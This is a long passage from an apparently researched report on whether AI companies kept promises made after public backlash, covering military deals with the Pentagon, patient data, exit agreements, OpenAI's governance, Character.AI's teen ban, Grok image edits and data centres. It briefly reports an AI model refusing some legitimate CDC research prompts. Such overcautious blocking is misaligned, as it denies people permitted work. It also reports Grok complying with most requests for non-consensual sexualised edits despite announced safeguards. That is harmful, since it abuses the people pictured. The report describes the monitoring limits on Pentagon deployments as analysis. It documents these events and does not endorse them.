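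Employees objected to the classified deal, as they had to Maven. More than 560 had signed an open letter against it by the time the news broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, and about 1,000 eventually signed. This time Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. A director resigned in June (Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and at least two DeepMind researchers resigned in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王 (2026)), a Chinese account of the BBC's reporting, says Google responded to the October resignations by saying that it reviews public-sector contracts under a consistent process that includes its AI principles.

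Some DeepMind staff now want a right they can enforce themselves, which management could not change just by editing a web page. Organisers want a collective agreement that would let employees refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, including technology for automated killing (Steinhorn (2026), *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). On 12 November two unions asked a British arbitration body to trigger a ballot at DeepMind (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*).

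### Why did Google drop the promise?

One explanation is that competition and government demand led Google to drop the promise. Manyika and Hassabis themselves cited the race for AI leadership. By 2025 Google's rivals were pursuing defence work, and Google had reasons to stay on good terms with a new administration, including the antitrust cases against the company.

A $200 million contract is less than 0.1% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so the direct payments don't explain much of the decision to drop the promise. The promise may have mattered more for its effect on Google's reputation as a supplier. In March 2026, more than a year after the deletion, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven. Those officials were presumably at least as reluctant in 2024, when the promise was still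 on Google's website.

Ignoring employees had also become less risky for Google. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' position, and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. By 2026 Google had more to fear from the Pentagon than from its staff, the reverse of 2018. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on limits in its contract, and by September had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

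But that threat came a year after Google deleted the promise, so it can't have caused the deletion. It explains why Google accepted such weak terms in April 2026, and perhaps why it has not brought the promise back.

Google's defenders can argue instead that the world had changed. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine, a democracy, relied on drones and software to defend itself, and a company that refuses all weapons work also refuses to help countries in that position. Hassabis said that "the world's become a much more dangerous place" and that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted. The technology had changed as well. Maven was a specific project that Google could decline, but the same Gemini model can draft an email or summarise intelligence about a target, so a rule about "principal purpose" gives little guidance on how it may be used.

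These are good reasons to rewrite the weapons clause but weaker reasons to delete it, partly because it already allowed cybersecurity and much else. Google could have permitted missile defence, for example, and still refused to let its AI select human targets unsupervised. In 2026, Turner drafted similar terms that required human control over each use of force, exempted defences against incoming munitions, and provided for a neutral auditor. An expert in military law called the draft "actually pretty good". The Pentagon would probably have rejected it, as it rejected Anthropic's terms, but in February 2025 nobody was demanding that Google accept every lawful use.

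New threats also do little to explain why Google dropped the surveillance clause. A more dangerous world may be a reason to help a democracy arm itself, but it is a much weaker reason to withdraw a promise not to violate internationally accepted norms. Manyika and Hassabis gave no reason for withdrawing it. If they thought the old list had become indefensible, they could have said so in their post. The changed world probably did influence Google's leaders, but business and political pressure better explains why they removed so much with so little explanation. This is an inference from the timing and the text, because no internal record of the decision is public.

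## Did military limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft hold when customers pushed back?

Like Google, other AI companies had rules about military work. OpenAI's usage policy banned it, Anthropic refused the Pentagon two specific uses, and Microsoft's terms ruled out mass surveillance of civilians. The companies set most of these limits before anyone had criticised their own military work, so they were not backlash pledges. The exception is a set of terms that OpenAI added to a Pentagon contract in March 2026, days after a public outcry. The other limits are still useful comparisons because court records and leaked documents show in unusual detail how customers pushed back against them.

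### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others", and gave developing or using weapons as an example, according to Army Technology. OpenAI still had a rule against weapons, but an army could now use its models for logistics, translation or planning.

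Hardly anyone noticed the deletion until The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported it two days later. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company had rewritten the policy to make it clearer and easier to read. The Decoder noted that he would not say whether the rule against harming others excluded military use in general. Clarifying a policy doesn't normally require removing one of its main prohibitions, so this was a silent revision.

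OpenAI later gave a better reason for deleting the ban. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. That would justify an exception for defensive cybersecurity, which OpenAI could have added in one sentence. It also suggests that OpenAI may have departed from its ban before deleting it, since most people would consider a project with a Pentagon agency military work.

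OpenAI then took on more defence work. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve systems that detect and respond to hostile drones. In June 2025 it won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, for uses such as data analysis and cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

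OpenAI reversed its ban on military use by 10 January 2024 without announcing the change. No particular scandal had prompted the ban, and large numbers of employees had not petitioned for it, as they had at Google. That may be why OpenAI could drop it and face only a few critical articles after two days of silence.

### The terms OpenAI added in March 2026

OpenAI signed a new agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms. OpenAI said the deal respected its prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and on handing the use of force to machines. Critics who read the contract language OpenAI published disagreed. In the personal blog post *Perfectly Transparent*, drew337494 pointed to the opening clause, which let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes".

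The objection depends on what American law allows. Data brokers sell records of people's movements, purchases and browsing, and government agencies can often buy them without a warrant. No person could read all of these records, but an AI model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. If building such profiles is lawful, a contract that allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes permits it.

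OpenAI employees publicly questioned the deal, and some ChatGPT users cancelled their accounts and moved to Anthropic's Claude, which reached number one in Apple's App Store, The Decoder reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*). OpenAI published additional terms on 2 March.

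| Subject | As first published | After 2 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | No change announced |
| Surveillance of Americans | Must comply with existing law | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased personal data |
| Intelligence agencies | No exclusion | The Pentagon affirms that agencies like the NSA will not use the service without a new agreement |
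| Autonomous weapons | The system may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change announced |

The clause on purchased data is an improvement because it addresses the case that critics had raised. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not protect Americans whose messages an analyst collects while watching a foreigner. The ban also begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI reads the ban as a limit on top of the law, but a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The rule on autonomous weapons has a similar weakness because it depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite.

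OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) presents the additions as clarifying what both sides had always intended. But according to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered" and that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. In The Intercept's view (2026), Altman's muddled messages that week raised further doubts about how far OpenAI would go for the government.

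These terms are a backlash pledge because OpenAI announced them in response to criticism, within days of it. They are so far untested. The two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it on 3 March, and nine months is little time for breaches on classified networks to come to light.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions before refusing to give up the last two. In June 2024 it announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but said its bans on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations still applied. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the policy also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order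 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", the latter meaning the use of weapons that select and attack people without a human decision.

For a long time the Pentagon did not object. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the portal that now carries Google's Gemini. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans.

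Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible things "existing law was not written to address". OpenAI's critics had the same worry about purchased data.

The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two bans would have barely restricted it in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who sets the limits.

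The Pentagon had a serious argument on that question. An elected government, unlike a software supplier, answers to voters and courts for how it fights, and an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a company's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who ran the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials phone the company in real time when they needed an exception to one of its bans. But a supplier is normally free to decide what it sells, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

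On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The judge in California later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

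Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

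### What the refusal cost

The threatened losses were far larger than the contract. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

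Anthropic had an interest in making these figures large, but the government did not rebut them. Most of the loss did not happen, at least in the first months, because Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. Lin answered that this was to be expected while an injunction protected the company.

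Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In San Francisco it challenged the designation made under a procurement statute, which defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the statute allows. The evidence included an email about a draft contract that Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here."

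The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic lost by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

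Reports that a court found the designation unlawful are therefore correct but incomplete. After the September ruling, Huamani (2026) explained in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Lin's decision still stands against the wider measures, such as the order to every agency and the ban on unrelated business with contractors. Neither ruling is necessarily final. Whitford (2026) noted in *US judge’s forceful rejection of Anthropic risk designation not courts' final word* that the government could appeal against Lin's.

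On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still rule against Anthropic.

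### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order, while Claude was still in military systems. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven, which the software company Palantir now supplies, grew out of the programme that Google left in 2018. It reportedly ran on Claude at the time of the strikes.

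One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

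None of this clearly breaks Anthropic's limit, which ruled out lethal weapons that act without a human decision but did not rule out using Claude to help choose targets. Anthropic had been open about the difference. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though many officers work at once and plan some strikes well in advance, so each approval may have taken longer. Even so, officers who have to keep up with that pace may do little more than confirm what the software suggests, which a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't prevent.

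As far as is known, Anthropic has kept its two limits, under the strongest business pressure of any company in this report. This finding is well supported for the contract, because a court examined the negotiations, but much less certain for the military's use of Claude, which Anthropic could not see. It also covers only the two uses Anthropic still restricted. The company's broader 2024 ban on using Claude with weapons had already weakened, and someone relying on that ban would not have expected to find Claude in a targeting system.

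### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The unit had more material than its own servers could hold, and its staff described the aim as "a million calls an hour". Much of the archive was stored in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told reporters that officers had used the archive to research bombing targets in Gaza.

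Microsoft's standard terms prohibited this. Brad Smith, its president, later wrote that the company does not "provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" and that it had insisted on this principle worldwide for more than two decades. Yet in May 2025, after months of protests, Microsoft had said a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

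Employees had been protesting through a group called No Azure for Apartheid. Two of them interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025 and lost their jobs. In August protesters set up camp at the company's headquarters, and seven people got into Smith's office and refused to leave. Microsoft fired four employees over that month's protests. It also hired a law firm for a second review, this time of the Guardian's findings.

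On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the Guardian's reporting had provided information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself, because it does not read customers' data. The reviewers had instead used Microsoft's own business records, including its accounts, emails and contracts.

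Much of Microsoft's work for Israel continued. Smith said the decision did not affect the company's cybersecurity work for the country, and the protest group complained that most of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military was intact. Unit 8200 had started moving its archive out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the August report, and intelligence sources told the Guardian that it planned to use Amazon's instead. The cut-off therefore inconvenienced the unit and may have deprived it of some AI tools, but the unit probably kept the recordings.

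From 2022, Microsoft's conduct did not match its stated principle, so the limit was reversed in practice, whether or not anyone senior knew what the recordings were. Since 25 September 2025, Microsoft has kept the limit, as far as outsiders can tell. It never announced the departure, because by its own account it did not know of one, but it did announce the correction, which is more than most companies in this report have done after being caught. It acted only after journalists had found what its own first review had missed.

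### Policy, contract and technical control

OpenAI's old ban, Anthropic's two limits and Microsoft's cut-off worked differently, which affected who could change each limit and who could check it.

| Form of the limit | Example | Who can change it | Who can check that the customer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public usage policy | OpenAI's ban before 2024 | The company alone, at any time | Anyone can read the rule, but few outsiders can see the use |
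| Contract | Anthropic's two bans | Both parties together | The customer, and the supplier if it has access |
| Technical control | Microsoft disabling Azure services | Whoever runs the system | Whoever runs the system |

A contract is harder to change than a web page because the other party has to agree, but its terms are usually secret. Outsiders know the details of Anthropic's terms mainly because the company went to court, and they know OpenAI's because it chose to publish extracts.

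Contractual limits can also be unenforceable in practice. According to the district court, the ordinary commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training that makes the model less willing to do certain things, software that detects and sometimes blocks harmful use as it happens, and the usage policy. The Pentagon's version lacked most of the second layer. It had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score but couldn't intervene. Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude to watch Americans, Anthropic would probably have found out only through press reports.

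Technical limits don't depend on the customer's honesty, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though nobody had meant to stop the agency from studying diseases. It is hard to determine from a question about a dangerous pathogen who is asking or why, whereas a contract can name the agency and the purpose.

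OpenAI says it has technical protections as well as contract terms, and that it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, keeps control of its safety software, and involves its own staff. Cloud-only deployment should make it difficult to build a model into a drone that has to keep working when it loses its connection. It does much less to prevent an analyst from using the model to find targets for other weapons or to search purchased data. Outsiders cannot test any of these protections, and Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that layers of secrecy would severely hinder anyone trying to understand what military AI does in war.

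When a supplier can enforce its limits technically, the customer has another reason to distrust it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion, held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised. Lin had considered much the same fear and found little evidence for it. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, then dropped that argument and relied on the danger of a sabotaged update. But the Pentagon's own contractors and staff tested every new model before use, and nothing in the record explained why those tests would miss a sabotaged one.

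Whichever judge was right, a defence ministry that shares the Pentagon's worry will prefer a supplier that cannot enforce its limits. Such a customer can get terms like those in Google's April 2026 agreement, which requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

### Does a limit survive only when breaking it costs more than the contract is worth?

The idea that companies adjust their military limits to suit their business fits OpenAI and Microsoft fairly well. Deleting the military ban brought OpenAI a few days of bad press in 2024, and the following year it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In March 2026, users were leaving and staff were complaining in public, so OpenAI asked for stricter terms within days. The Pentagon had just dropped one supplier, which gave it reason to agree. Microsoft disabled the services that had become embarrassing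 and kept the rest of the business.

Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern. Hegseth had told Amodei the consequences before he refused. Accepting would have saved a contract worth up to $200 million and removed a threat to billions of dollars of revenue. Perhaps Amodei thought that Hegseth was bluffing or that the courts would intervene, but that only reduces the expected loss. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, and Anthropic saw only a one-in-ten chance of losing it, the expected loss would still be $300 million, more than the contract was worth.

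The claim holds only if Anthropic would have lost something at least as large by giving in. Some employees and customers chose the company for its position on safety and might have left. Refusing also brought a rush of ChatGPT users to Claude that weekend, though Amodei could hardly have counted on that. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". If that counts as a loss, the claim is true of any limit a company keeps, because one can always say the company must have valued the limit more than the money. No case could then contradict the claim, so it wouldn't be much use for predicting the next one.

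When a company's leaders have no strong reason of their own to keep a limit, it tends to last as long as breaking it would hurt the company, and outsiders can increase that harm for a while. Leaders who do have such a reason can keep the limit even if the company loses much more than the contract. But Anthropic is only one case, so it can't show how common such leaders are or whether the company would refuse again with more to lose. Anthropic kept these two limits while dropping others, and it has also revised its separate safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, over time.

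The $200 million was also a poor measure of the pressure, because the Pentagon, unlike an ordinary customer such as a bank, can order other companies to stop dealing with a supplier whose terms it dislikes. In Baron and Diermeier's model, activists push a company towards concessions by harming it. Here the harm came from the customer and pushed against such concessions. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members now feared the same treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that it would discourage professionals from discussing the risks of AI openly.

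The Pentagon could still get AI from other companies after Anthropic refused. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and within two months OpenAI and Google had both signed classified agreements built around lawful use. By September, officials expected to finish moving their classified work off Claude in October, Vincent reported. The surveillance terms that OpenAI won after the outcry may be weak, but they now apply to a system the Pentagon is using, while the Pentagon is phasing out the system covered by Anthropic's stricter terms.

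## Have promises made after scandals over data, users and company control been kept?

The promises in this section protect hospital patients, former employees, teenagers, people whose photos are online and residents near data centres. These groups have much less power over a company than the military customer that could punish Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a refusal. Regulators took up some of these groups' complaints, and two state attorneys general got one of OpenAI's promises in writing.

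### DeepMind and British patient data

Streams was an app that warned doctors and nurses when a patient was at risk of acute kidney injury. DeepMind developed it with the Royal Free, a public hospital trust in London, which gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2016, after New Scientist revealed how much data the trust had handed over, members of the public complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. That year, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman said patient data would "at no stage" be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", according to Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018).

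The regulator ruled in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, partly because it had not properly told patients where their records were going, according to ITPro's *Handing NHS data over to Google really isn’t a healthy move*. The ruling concerned the hospital's conduct and did not require anyone to keep Suleyman's promise.

The pressure on the promise came from Google, DeepMind's owner. In November 2018 Google disclosed plans for a central health unit in California, and days later DeepMind announced that Google would take over Streams, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health privacy advocates worry DeepMind will break its promise*. Julia Powles, a New York University researcher who had previously criticised the project, called this "trust demolition", Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported. The Royal Free replied that DeepMind's processing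 of the data had not changed and that "nothing will change without our consent". DeepMind still promised to keep the data "strictly separate" from Google's other projects and products, Computer Weekly reported.

The hospitals had some control over the transfer. According to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* (2018), Google had to renegotiate its contracts with six NHS trusts, and only Yeovil District Hospital declined to transfer, saying it did not need Streams at the time. But Google dissolved the panel of outside experts that DeepMind had appointed to monitor its use of medical data, Medical Device Network reported. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) had linked to several of the hospital contracts in its last annual report so that anyone could read the terms, and patients lost that source of information just as Google took charge of their data.

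Google kept this promise only on a narrow reading. No evidence has emerged that it linked patient records to people's Google accounts or used them in its other products. But when the transfer was completed in September 2019, the Streams app itself became a Google product, and it could not work without patient data. People who worried in 2016 that Google would get hold of hospital records probably would not have thought Suleyman's words allowed this. Google and DeepMind announced the transfer openly but denied that it changed the promise. A verdict of "reversed" is defensible because the promise named Google's "products or services", but the narrower reading is a little more reasonable because the hospitals had legal control over the data. Google said in 2021 that it was retiring the app.

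### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement later, could lose all their vested equity (the stake in OpenAI they had already earned), which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

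Sam Altman answered that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Even if this is true, a threat to take away people's equity can keep them quiet without the company ever carrying it out. Altman apologised for the policy and said it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported.

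On 23 May OpenAI made a broader promise. In a statement reprinted by Quartz, it said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and "release former employees from existing nondisparagement obligations unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". A mutual clause also stops the company from criticising the employee. OpenAI presumably had such clauses with some senior people, which would explain why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees.

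There is good evidence that OpenAI followed through. It told former employees in a message that day that it had not cancelled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg reporters saw the message. OpenAI also said it would not enforce terms that stopped people from recruiting its staff.

OpenAI was a private company, so staff could sell their equity mainly in sales that it organised. A former employee shut out of those sales could still have kept the equity but lost most of its value. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI would let former employees take part in the sales on the same terms as current employees.

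Former employees have since tested the promise. In April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal court to hear their objections to OpenAI's restructuring plan, which the company badly wanted to succeed. OpenAI had an obvious reason to threaten their equity if it still could, but no such threat is publicly known. Confidence is fairly high that OpenAI has kept the pledge so far, though outsiders don't know how many people remain under mutual clauses.

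### Who controls OpenAI?

Those twelve people were objecting to a plan OpenAI had announced in December 2024. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a nonprofit, which later controlled a business that could raise money from investors. The plan would turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares. Former employees, charities and academics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to stop the plan.

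On 5 May 2025, OpenAI changed its plan and said it would "continue to be overseen and controlled by that nonprofit". It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The pledge was therefore made under public backlash, but it was less voluntary than most because the attorneys general could have gone to court over the original plan.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. The restructuring took effect on 28 October that year. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new company, slightly less than Microsoft. But special voting rights let the foundation appoint the company's entire board and remove any director, whatever the size of its stake.

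Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out conditions in a statement of no objection:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of making sure advanced AI benefits humanity, and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit, and it can order the company to halt the release of a model.
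- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.
- Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), a signed document dated the day before the restructuring, contains the state's conditions. Its opening statements also describe OpenAI's plans to hire more people and expand its offices in California, so the state apparently cared about keeping a large employer as well as protecting a charity.

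Critics can reasonably say that the nonprofit's control is weak. When the restructuring took effect, almost the same people sat on the nonprofit's and the company's boards, so one is unlikely to overrule the other. Delaware asked for only two directors who did not sit on both. The attorneys general also accepted the end of the cap on investors' returns, which had reserved any profits above it for the nonprofit. But OpenAI had announced that change in the same May statement, so removing the cap did not break the pledge.

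OpenAI was still operating under this structure in late 2026, as far as is publicly known. It has kept the pledge as an ordinary reader would have understood it, because the nonprofit still has the legal power to choose who runs the company. Confidence is high about the legal arrangement but low about whether the foundation would use its power against the company's financial interests. Outsiders would probably learn that the safety committee had stopped a release only if OpenAI or an insider disclosed it.

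### Teenagers on Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that play fictional characters, friends and romantic partners. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its bots, died by suicide. Other families sued in 2025, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots that September. On 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

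Character.AI announced the next day that it would remove "the ability for users under 18 to engage in open-ended chat" by 25 November. Until then it would limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day. This went further than California's new law on companion chatbots, which required warnings and safety procedures but let minors keep chatting.

The company carried out the ban in November 2025 and moved teenagers to other features, such as interactive stories with more limited choices. The commercial cost seems to have been modest. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, and its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said fewer than 10 percent described themselves as under 18. But that figure would not include teenagers who had lied about their age, and they are the users who make the promise hard to keep.

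Character.AI said it would identify minors by estimating users' ages from their behavior on the service and using an outside company to check those it was unsure about. If, for example, two million users were minors and the checks missed one in ten, 200,000 children would still be talking to the bots, though the company could truthfully say it had banned them. The real error rate isn't public. An independent tester could measure part of it by opening accounts as a teenager with a false birthday and counting how many stayed open. This would be much stronger evidence than journalists' reports that the ban took effect.

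Character.AI kept its pledge in the sense that it closed open-ended chat to users it identified as minors, and it has not announced a retreat. Confidence is low that the ban keeps most minors out. The company still has a reason to check ages leniently, because stricter checks annoy adults and send some of them to competitors. Lawsuits give it a reason to be strict, including one that Kentucky's attorney general brought in January 2026, the same month the company agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

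### Grok and people in photographs

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, began asking Grok, the chatbot developed by his company xAI, to edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations.

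X first let only paying subscribers make images through the Grok account, which critics said merely put a price on the abuse. On 14 January 2026 it announced technical measures to stop the account from allowing "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including by paying users.

Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok right after the announcement and again in late January. They uploaded ordinary photos of themselves and one another and asked the chatbot to make the images sexualised or humiliating, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in the second. The drop is too small to show that xAI had solved the problem, especially since the reporters may not have repeated the same requests. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI sent its usual automatic reply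 accusing the media of lying.

The reporters used the Grok chatbot rather than the public account on X, and noted that the account was no longer producing images in such numbers. X's promise to restrict "the Grok account" did not cover the separate app and website, a distinction that would have mattered to hardly anyone worried about these images.

The verdict is therefore "kept by narrow reading", with the first departure in the days after 14 January 2026. X announced no exception for the chatbot, but there was a fairly clear business reason to leave one, since xAI had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals. These tests are almost a year old and don't show how later versions of Grok behave, so the verdict applies only to early 2026.

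### OpenAI's promises to communities near data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters backed restrictions on data centres or rejected proposals that favoured data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026). Two days later, OpenAI published a National Community Compact. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action".

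OpenAI also said it had been working on the commitments before the vote (Moon, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*, 2026). That is plausible, because much of the compact repeats an earlier promise. In January, OpenAI had pledged that its Stargate data centres would not raise electricity prices for nearby residents (Semafor, *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices*, 2026). Either way, the compact counts as a backlash pledge, because communities had been objecting to data centres for months before they voted.

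Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, and Sataua describe promises that outsiders could check.

| Promise | What an outsider could check | Where OpenAI has room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need | Utility contracts and regulators' decisions on rates | How much of a shared power line serves one site |
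| Give financial assurances in case a project is delayed, reduced or cancelled | Whether a guarantee exists, and its size | How large the guarantee must be |
| Not require officials to sign a non-disclosure agreement before talks | Officials' accounts and public records | Exceptions for security, trade secrets and "competitively sensitive information" |
| Publish construction plans and noise projections before building | The date of publication | How much detail to include |
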